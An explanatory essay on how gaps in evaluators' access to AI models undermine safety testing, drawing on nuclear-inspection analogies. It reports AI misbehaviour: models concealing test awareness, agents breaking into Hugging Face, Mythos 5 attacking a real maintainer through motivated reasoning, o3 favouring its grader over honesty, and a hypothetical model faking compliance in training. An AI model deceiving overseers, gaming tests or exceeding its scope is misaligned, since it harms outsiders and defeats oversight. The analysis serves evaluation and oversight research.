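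Evaluators run similar tests on successive models and compare the results, so missing one model also removes a point of comparison for the next. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the UK institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Together, these figures suggest that the newer model notices tests more often and mentions them less. An evaluator who had missed the predecessor would not have known about this change and might have found the 2.3 per cent figure reassuring.

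Evaluators themselves also leave models out of these series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a result. A missing model probably matters less to METR than a broken seal does to a nuclear inspector, because the results for earlier and later models give some idea of what the missing one could do.

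The objection gets weaker as access improves. Evaluators have more continuity to lose when they observe a model during its development, as some are starting to do. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 and the final release candidates. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing models throughout training, evaluation and internal deployment. If OpenAI suspended that access in the second month, Apollo would lose track of changes it had been following, much as nuclear inspectors do when they lose access to a plant.

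### When a released model stays the same

A developer can also leave a model unchanged after release. xAI said it released the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through the final round of safety tests. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can keep an identical copy indefinitely. If nothing changes, an old result should still hold.

This works for the weights, but developers keep changing what surrounds them, which is why AISI would ideally test models again after release.

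Behaviour can change even when the software doesn't. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. The update had a built-in delay of several months, so someone who tested a printer the day after the update would have found nothing wrong, even though the same software would later reject the cartridge. A model with fixed weights could in principle change its behaviour in the same way, in response to a date or some other clue.

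If the developer freezes the weights and documents the configuration, an evaluator can still rely on most of an old result. More often, the developer has moved on to a new model by the time the evaluator returns.

### How much can change during a gap

METR's time horizon, a measure of ability, gives a rough idea of how much new models' abilities may have changed. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it should complete about half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert would need, not by how long the model works. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

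If the time horizon doubles every d months, a gap of g months allows it to grow by a factor of:

2^(g/d)

With d = 4, the best model's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^0.29, or about 1.2, over a gap of five weeks (about 1.15 months), and by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, over a gap of six months. If the best model had a time horizon of five hours when the evaluator lost access, the best model when the evaluator returned would have a time horizon of about six hours after the five-week gap, or about fourteen hours after the six-month gap.

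The value of d depends on the period and the tasks. METR's original task set gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The larger set it introduced in January 2026 gave 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023, so four months is a convenient round figure. With 131 days, growth over six months would be a factor of 2.6 instead of 2.8.

| Length of gap | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 2 months |
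|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Five weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Six months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

The two-month column is hypothetical, but a months-long METR study of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic gives some reason to include it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the study found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The finding rests on an internal Anthropic index, not on time horizons, so it does not show that d has fallen to two months. It does suggest that an estimate based mostly on older, public models could understate the rate of progress.

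Outsiders can't check this finding in much detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

The formula describes smooth growth, but evaluators see progress in jumps, when a developer releases a new model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later with a time horizon of about twelve. With d = 4, the formula would have predicted less than eight hours. An evaluator shut out for only the week of the release would have missed the whole jump. One shut out for the two months before it would have missed no new Opus release,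 though Anthropic's internal versions were presumably changing throughout.

The size of the jump is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may have been barely better than its predecessor or more than ten times better. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

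The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons, and the formula uses only the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An evaluator can therefore be more confident in "2.8 times as long" than in "fourteen hours".

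Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the problem affects today's strongest models less than it affected older ones.

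Even with a perfect value of d, the evaluator would learn only about ability. No similar formula exists for how likely a model is to deceive its users or evade its developer's controls, and training could make either behavior more or less likely.

### Copies and missing history

A gap in AI evaluation may be easier to repair than one in nuclear safeguards in one respect, because a developer can copy software exactly. If the developer saved a checkpoint on the day access stopped and another on the day it resumed, an evaluator could test both later. A nuclear inspector can't go back and measure a uranium stockpile as it was on an earlier date.

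Copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact, so an evaluator who found every checkpoint in its place would have no evidence about whether a copy had gone elsewhere or whether someone was running the copy for an undeclared purpose. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem. If someone removes 34 kilograms of uranium from a store, the store is that much lighter, and inspectors may notice when they check it against the records.

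A saved model also doesn't contain a history of its own use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert their developers or their successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to do so.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
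- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

An evaluator who returns after a gap can test for the tendency and examine how well detection works now, but the claims about training and internal deployment concern the past. Suppose a model tampered with a colleague's test results in March and the developer kept no log of what it did. The evaluator could test the same model a thousand times in June without learning about the tampering, because using a model doesn't change its weights.

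Such events sometimes leave traces. OpenAI could reconstruct much of what its agents had done before and during the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into an improvised message board and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Nobody acted on the traces in time, and OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

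The third step needs a qualification because some events leave no trace that the evaluator can later find and read. The number of such events depends largely on the records the developer kept.

### What a test of the finished model can miss

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests can miss risks that appeared earlier, even if the evaluators have enough time and test well.

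Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding evaluators. Some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the people and controls around the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use and how it responds to a warning. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

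Training can also hide a problem that was once visible. In an invented example, a model halfway through training writes in its reasoning that it will follow the rules for now so that its developers don't correct it. The developers notice and train it on examples with more acceptable reasoning, and by the end of training such remarks have disappeared. The model may have lost the tendency, or it may only have stopped writing about it, and a test of the final checkpoint could give the same result either way.

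The developers in this example acted reasonably, but Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns that many corrections like theirs can together train a model to hide its reasoning. To judge whether that has happened, an outsider would need to know what the developers saw, what they changed in response and how often they did so.

It also matters where the bad reasoning appeared. A model that pretends to be well behaved in an evaluator's artificial test is worrying, but it is worse if the model did so in its actual training tasks and succeeded at them, because training would have repeatedly rewarded the pretence. An evaluator with only the checkpoints can't distinguish these cases and would need to see the training data.

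Apollo acknowledges a limit to its argument. A model that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, escapes detection in the final checkpoint only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do in other situations. If both are true from the start of training, watching the training may not help either. Apollo is very uncertain but thinks scheming would probably be much easier to spot during training.

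Apollo also has a stake in this conclusion, since it intends to carry out such assessments. But its joint work with OpenAI provides some evidence that relevant behaviour changes during training. That work found that during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), models could increasingly favour what they believed their grader wanted over what users had asked for.

If Apollo is right, an evaluator loses more by being absent for two weeks during training than for two weeks after release. A model usually changes more slowly once it is released, though the weeks just after release may feel more urgent.

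### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how it behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar with ordinary software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched the car to a cleaner mode. The problem arises whenever a system behaves differently during a test, and as Kovařík and colleagues point out, this doesn't require consciousness or desires.

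Language models increasingly write about tests in their reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the rate rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. Some models also searched for files with names such as "grader.py" that might show how the evaluator would score them.

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent. An evaluator with black-box access could not have found the 6.5 per cent figure.

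A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a large difference to the results. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks.

Suppose an evaluator measured a covert-action rate of 24 per cent before a gap and 13 per cent after it. The new version might be better behaved, or it might just recognise the test more often. In the o3 experiment, the test-aware remarks alone produced a difference of about that size. If the evaluator had tested the versions in between, or watched the developer change the training, it might have been able to tell which explanation was right.

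In a calculation from Kovařík and colleagues, a company starts with a 50 per cent chance that its coding model is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code about 1 per cent of the time. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. A misaligned model would have a 0.99^1000 chance of passing them all, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company can be almost certain that the model is safe.

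The paper calls this calculation naive because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. To extend the paper's example, if a misaligned model recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests can expose it.

| Tests the model recognises | Tests that could expose it | Chance it is misaligned after passing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |
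| 72% | 280 | 6% |
| 80% | 200 | 12% |
| 95% | 50 | 38% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

The rows for 72 and 80 per cent use the recognition rates of Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, though nothing suggests that either model was misaligned in this way. Raising the rate from 72 to 80 per cent roughly doubles the doubt that remains after the model passes the same 1,000 tests, and if the model recognises every test, the company learns nothing from the results.

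Evaluators who return to an unfamiliar version of a model lack a reasonable estimate of how often it recognises their tests, which they might have had if they had followed its development. They would have to measure this before they knew how far to trust a test that found no problems, and measuring it may require access to the model's reasoning and internal activity.

### Which old results still help

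A gap weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model could break into a practice network in April, its successor can probably do so in October, because developers rarely try to make their models less capable. But if the April model failed, the October model may well succeed. An evaluator can therefore assume that later models keep a dangerous ability, but has to test again before concluding that they lack one.

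This applies to a model's underlying ability, not to what the filters let users get from the product or to the model's tendencies. The successor to a model that deceived testers in April may be more honest, or it may be better at deceiving them.

With enough access and time, an evaluator can use new tests to settle most questions about what the current model can do. New tests can settle fewer questions about how the model tends to behave when nobody is testing it, and hardly any about what the company or its models did during the gap.

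### Where AI evaluation differs from safeguards

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on legal obligation, because a treaty requires Iran to admit inspectors, while most AI companies admit evaluators by choice. An interviewee said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators may therefore hesitate to complain publicly about a gap, in case the company prolongs it.

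AI evaluators also have no agreed quantity that indicates danger. Nuclear inspectors can use the significant quantity and their timeliness goals to judge when a gap has lasted too long, but AI evaluators cannot judge danger in the same way from a 2.8-fold increase in a model's time horizon. A model might become much better at routine programming without getting closer to causing any serious harm, or a small improvement might let it complete the last step of a cyberattack.

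Companies have set their own thresholds, but these leave room for disagreement. Anthropic's policy includes one for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's findings and thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. By contrast, nuclear inspectors and states seldom argue about how much missing uranium would matter, though they do argue about how much is missing.

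Nuclear inspectors mainly check whether anyone has diverted material from its declared use, since fuel in a power reactor is not a weapon. An AI model, by contrast, can cause harm without leaving its developer's computers and while doing its assigned work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems before release.

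Outside tests have often come too late for this risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators finished their safety tests of GPT-5 only after the company had begun using the model widely inside. xAI said that its evaluators finished before wide internal use. For an evaluator in a situation like OpenAI's, a gap of a few weeks before release would add to a much longer period that nobody outside the company had seen.

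## Which AI evidence can be rebuilt afterwards

How much an evaluator can later learn about a period without access depends mainly on what the developer, and sometimes the evaluator, saved at the time. The labels "delayed", "replaced" and "lost" fit AI evidence fairly well, though AI evaluators don't use them and sorting the evidence this way is an inference. Delayed evidence still exists and can be examined later. A new test can replace missing evidence, but only evidence about the current situation.

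| Evidence | What must survive | If it survives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The exact file, and software that can still run it | Delayed | Replaced by tests of a later model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The files, with their order and stage of training | Delayed | Lost, since retraining gives at best a similar model |
| Training data and reward code | Each version, and a record of when training used it | Delayed | Mostly lost |
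| Test transcripts | Full answers, reasoning and actions, with the settings | Delayed | Replaced, if someone can repeat the test on the same model |
| Internal-use logs | What staff asked the model to do, and what it did | Delayed | Lost, apart from traces in other systems |
| Past configurations | Dated copies of prompts, tools, filters and settings | Delayed | Lost, though the current configuration gives a new baseline |
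| Staff recollection | Notes from the time, and staff who are free to talk | Delayed, but less reliable as time passes | Lost |
| Decisions during the gap | A dated record of what the developer saw and did | The reasons are delayed, but the chance to object is lost | Lost |

Reward code is the software that scores a model's outputs during training. The table assumes that evaluators can establish that a saved file is the original, which is a separate problem. It also assumes that the developer lets them use the file. Such cooperation was one of the differences between the South African and North Korean cases.

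The rows depend on one another. For example, an evaluator who has the weights without the filters can test the model but not the product people used.

Decisions are easy to overlook because a developer can make them without leaving a trace in the model. For example, a developer who notices bad behaviour may go back to an earlier checkpoint, fix the reward code and train again from there. If the developer then deletes the abandoned branch, the remaining checkpoints form an unbroken series with no sign that anything went wrong. Apollo Research proposes that developers record each important change to a training run and what prompted it.

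### Transcripts that revealed a missed incident

Stored transcripts can reveal events that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

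The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. The UK's AI Security Institute has also scanned around 40,000 archived transcripts since its own incident in July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

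These searches can miss things too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the monitors failed to flag the most serious of Anthropic's incidents because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. Anthropic's large scan did find that incident again, which is some evidence that it works better than the monitors.

The version of the reasoning that was saved also matters. Developers often show outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In the UK institute's later experiments, between 15 and 45 per cent of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained what looked like a refusal to continue. The institute believes the separate model that wrote the summaries produced these refusals. An evaluator who had kept only the summaries might have concluded that the tested model had refused a task it was carrying out.

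### The UK institute's reconstruction

UK AISI had both a transcript and continued access to the model when it investigated its July incident. It had been testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network while they had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

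During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. The institute's researchers wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if the evidence that they were real had been clearer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe how they tested this:

1. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary from just before a key step in the attack.
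2. They edited the summary to make the situation clearer. One edit stated that the model was on the live public internet, and another that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program invented the replies to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

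The experiment used nine levels of editing, from zero to 16 edits at a time in steps of two. Each of the ten models was tested 25 times at each level, for 225 runs per model. A run counted as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate in that last condition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

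Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the goal of completing the task.

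Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 found new evidence for a simulation during the attack, since its output described the situation as a simulation more often as the attack continued. To check this, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, assess what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 runs. Claude Opus 5 classified the evidence as pointing away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, towards a link in one, and neither way in six.

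The reconstruction was not an exact replay, because the researchers replaced misleading words in all their experiments. The original summary, for example, had called real people "personas". Replacing these words made the results on motivated reasoning more convincing, but it means the experiments don't show how much the original wording contributed to the incident.

The answers also depended on the question. Most models in the main comparison continued attacks that, according to their own answers, would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers clearly conflicted with behaviour in just three models. A saved model has no memory of the original test, so its answers are results of a new experiment rather than an account of the old one.

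### Were the newer models better behaved?

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the institute also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models through them several times each.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
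| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Some of these figures should be read with caution. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in a longer test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were made up, so it may behave differently on a network it believes is real. Opus 5 was one of the tested models, but it also helped run the simulations and classified the results, which could have introduced a bias.

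Anthropic and the institute both published their analyses on 23 October 2026. They agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that Anthropic's newer models did much better. They disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. The institute said it couldn't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

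Anthropic has some evidence from its own training records. In its September study of the earlier incidents, it found that biased reasoning had generally decreased from one released model to the next. When it added more exercises aimed at good behaviour to training, biased reasoning became less common on a test it had kept out of training. It did not find a single root cause for the problem in Mythos 5.

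The institute's evidence is what the models wrote while working on the exercises. In only 2 per cent of runs did Mythos 5 consider that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, whereas the newer models tended to write that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. A better-trained model would give those reasons, but so might one that had noticed the test.

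Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's training result is the more direct evidence of a cause, but the model might have recognised that test as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a related complaint about a later model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested seemed to influence the model's choices in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three recent models, but did little to estimate how much this changed its behaviour.

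Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by removing remarks about tests from a newer model's reasoning, as Apollo and OpenAI did with o3, and checking whether the model attacks more often. They could also compare checkpoints from before and after Anthropic added the new training exercises. The institute could attempt the first experiment if it had enough control over the model's reasoning, but the second is possible only if Anthropic kept the checkpoints and would share them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they didn't have enough information about the training to explain the behaviour with confidence.

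Reconstructions also seem better at ranking models than at measuring how often they misbehave. In Anthropic's replication of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In the institute's exercises, the rate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was 1 per cent or less. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two studies simulated different situations and counted different actions. But an evaluator who had only one of the studies might be far too confident about how a model would behave in other situations.

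### What the o3 checkpoints showed

Researchers can use checkpoints from a single training run to see when a behaviour developed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used them to study whether OpenAI's o3 learned to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates a model's outputs in training. This is hard to test directly, because a model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

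The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same checkpoint opposite beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had made a promise to a supervisor and had to break it to finish. If the grader's wishes made no difference, the two copies should have broken the promise about equally often.

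| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference. With only the later checkpoint, the researchers would still have found the 78-point difference, but they couldn't have told whether it had been there from the start. The earlier checkpoint showed that most of it had developed during training.

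Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. If the cause were that later checkpoints had absorbed the invented documents more thoroughly, they should also have become more sensitive to the wishes of users and developers. Training is therefore the more likely cause, although the size of the trend varied from test to test.

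Old transcripts would have been less useful than the checkpoints. In tests designed to reveal attempts to please the grader, two checkpoints from the o3 line wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour. The researchers also had to train the checkpoints further to change the models' beliefs, which is impossible with a transcript.

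The study doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because the checkpoints came from a run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. Safety training might have reduced the tendency or only hidden it. To find out which, researchers would need to run the same test on the released model and on checkpoints from its safety training.

Apollo suggests using neighbouring checkpoints to trace a change to its cause. If two of them behave very differently, the developer can share just the training data used between them. The more checkpoints the developer kept, the further this narrows the search. Suppose it saved 17 at equal intervals, and a bad tendency is absent from the first and present in the last. If the tendency appeared once and stayed, an evaluator can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of the run and repeat. Four tests narrow the search to one-sixteenth of the training.

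This shortcut fails if a tendency appears and then is no longer visible, which is the case that worries Apollo most. Neither the first nor the last checkpoint would show the tendency, so the evaluator would have to test the checkpoints in between without any particular reason to suspect them.

### Why a later test can be better, or can mislead

A test run after a gap in access can be better than the one the evaluator missed, because methods improve. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the incidents it later found. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added one to its tests, and anyone who has the weights of older models could run it on them too.

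Better methods also changed Anthropic's view of incidents it had already disclosed. In July it said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had rerun the models from several points in the transcripts with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. It concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Both methods required the models as well as the transcripts.

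Another advantage of a saved model is that its training can't have included a test written after the model was saved. A newer model may have been trained on an older test. Suppose an evaluator has a test of 200 tasks, and a new model can solve half of such tasks without having memorised the answers. If 40 of the tasks were in its training data and it solves all 40 from memory, plus half of the other 160, it will score 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. An evaluator who recorded 50 per cent for the previous model would wrongly conclude that the new model was more capable.

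However, old models can be misled by their surroundings. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial, even though it was released in June 2026. If evaluators test the same weights in 2030, the model may find many more clues like this, including unfamiliar software versions, and may behave as it would in a simulation. Evaluators could set the clock back, but they would also need software from the period.

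The evaluator's own set-up is also part of the configuration, and it can change as much as the developer's. The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. By then it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A lower rate of misbehaviour in the new set-up wouldn't by itself show that the models had improved. For a fair comparison, the institute would need to run old and new models under the same conditions, as it did in its 100 simulated exercises.

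### What developers have promised to keep

These later tests require the developer to have kept the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, even if they are never released.

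A preserved model may still be unavailable, because Anthropic normally stops offering models when it retires them. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model and others can request API access, so evaluators could still repeat old tests on it. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every future model.

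Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would also end if the company did. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi argues that it would be practical for Anthropic to arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case. An evaluator might face the same problem sooner if a developer were sold or went bankrupt and the new owner saw no reason to keep old files.

Anthropic's commitment does not mention intermediate checkpoints, such as the early version of Opus 4.6 involved in the January incident. The commitment would require Anthropic to keep that version only if its use inside the company counted as "significant", a term the commitment doesn't define. If Anthropic has deleted that version, investigators can read what it did in January but can't test how it would have behaved given different evidence.

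Other developers may have similar policies, and a developer can keep files without promising to. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so it had probably kept the checkpoints in the July 2026 study for more than a year. But one training run doesn't establish that OpenAI will keep checkpoints from later ones. Models with public weights are more likely to remain available, but developers don't necessarily publish their intermediate checkpoints.

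Developers have reasons not to keep every checkpoint, since the files take up a lot of storage and thieves could steal any stored copy. If a training run produces 500 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each, they fill 1,000 terabytes. Keeping a selection would still be useful, particularly if it included checkpoints from before and after major training changes and any version that staff used widely.

Weights are also only one of the kinds of evidence in the table. Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights also covers a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use, but it doesn't mention system prompts, filters or logs of internal use. An evaluator who expects to need those would have to ask for them in a contract before the developer deletes them.

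## Proving that a model or record was not changed

An evaluator who returns after a gap and receives a saved checkpoint needs to know that it is the original file. Nuclear inspectors can answer the same question about a container by checking its seal. A cryptographic commitment serves much the same purpose for a file and takes almost no effort. Showing that people were using the model in that file is much harder.

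### How to seal a file

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single digit in the file gives a different one. No one has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

A developer could commit to a checkpoint as follows:

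1. The developer generates a long random number and adds it to the start of the file.
2. It runs the hash function on the result and gets a code.
3. It gives the code to an outsider, who records the date. The developer keeps the file and the random number.
4. Months later, it reveals both to the evaluator.
5. The evaluator computes the code again. If it matches the one the outsider holds, the file is the same.

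The random number stops people from guessing what is in the file. Nobody could guess terabytes of weights, but a log entry might contain only "filter on" or "filter off". Without the random number, anyone with the code could hash both phrases and see which one matched the code.

The evaluator can check the weights while they stay on the developer's servers, but needs some assurance that the server is hashing the file, since it could instead return a saved copy of the earlier hash.

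Developers can also link the codes for a log that grows every day by computing each day's code from that day's entries and the previous day's code. If someone later deletes a day's entries, the codes from that day onwards no longer match.

Such codes would help investigators who depend on a company's records. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. Investigators in that position who already held codes for the logs could check that nobody had edited the logs since the codes were made.

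### What a matching code proves

A matching code proves that this exact file existed when the outsider received the code, but not that the file was accurate. A developer could edit a log in the morning and send the outsider a code for the edited version in the afternoon. Daily codes leave less time for such edits than a single code at the end of a gap.

A developer could also submit codes for two versions of the same log and later reveal only the more convenient one. To prevent this, the outsider can keep a list of every code, and the evaluator can ask the developer to account for all of them.

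If the developer deletes a checkpoint, nobody can rebuild it from its 64-character code. Even a harmless change, such as converting the weights to another format, produces a different code. The developer therefore has to keep the original file unchanged.

The main limit for an evaluator is that a matching hash doesn't show that anyone was using the model in the file, or that the developer had no other models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that some version of a system passed a test, and that people who later use a system with the same name are getting that version. A hash identifies the version that passed, but the second claim needs other evidence.

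### Asking the same questions again

Developers may have a motive to give evaluators one version of a model and customers another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the version that does best in outside tests may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

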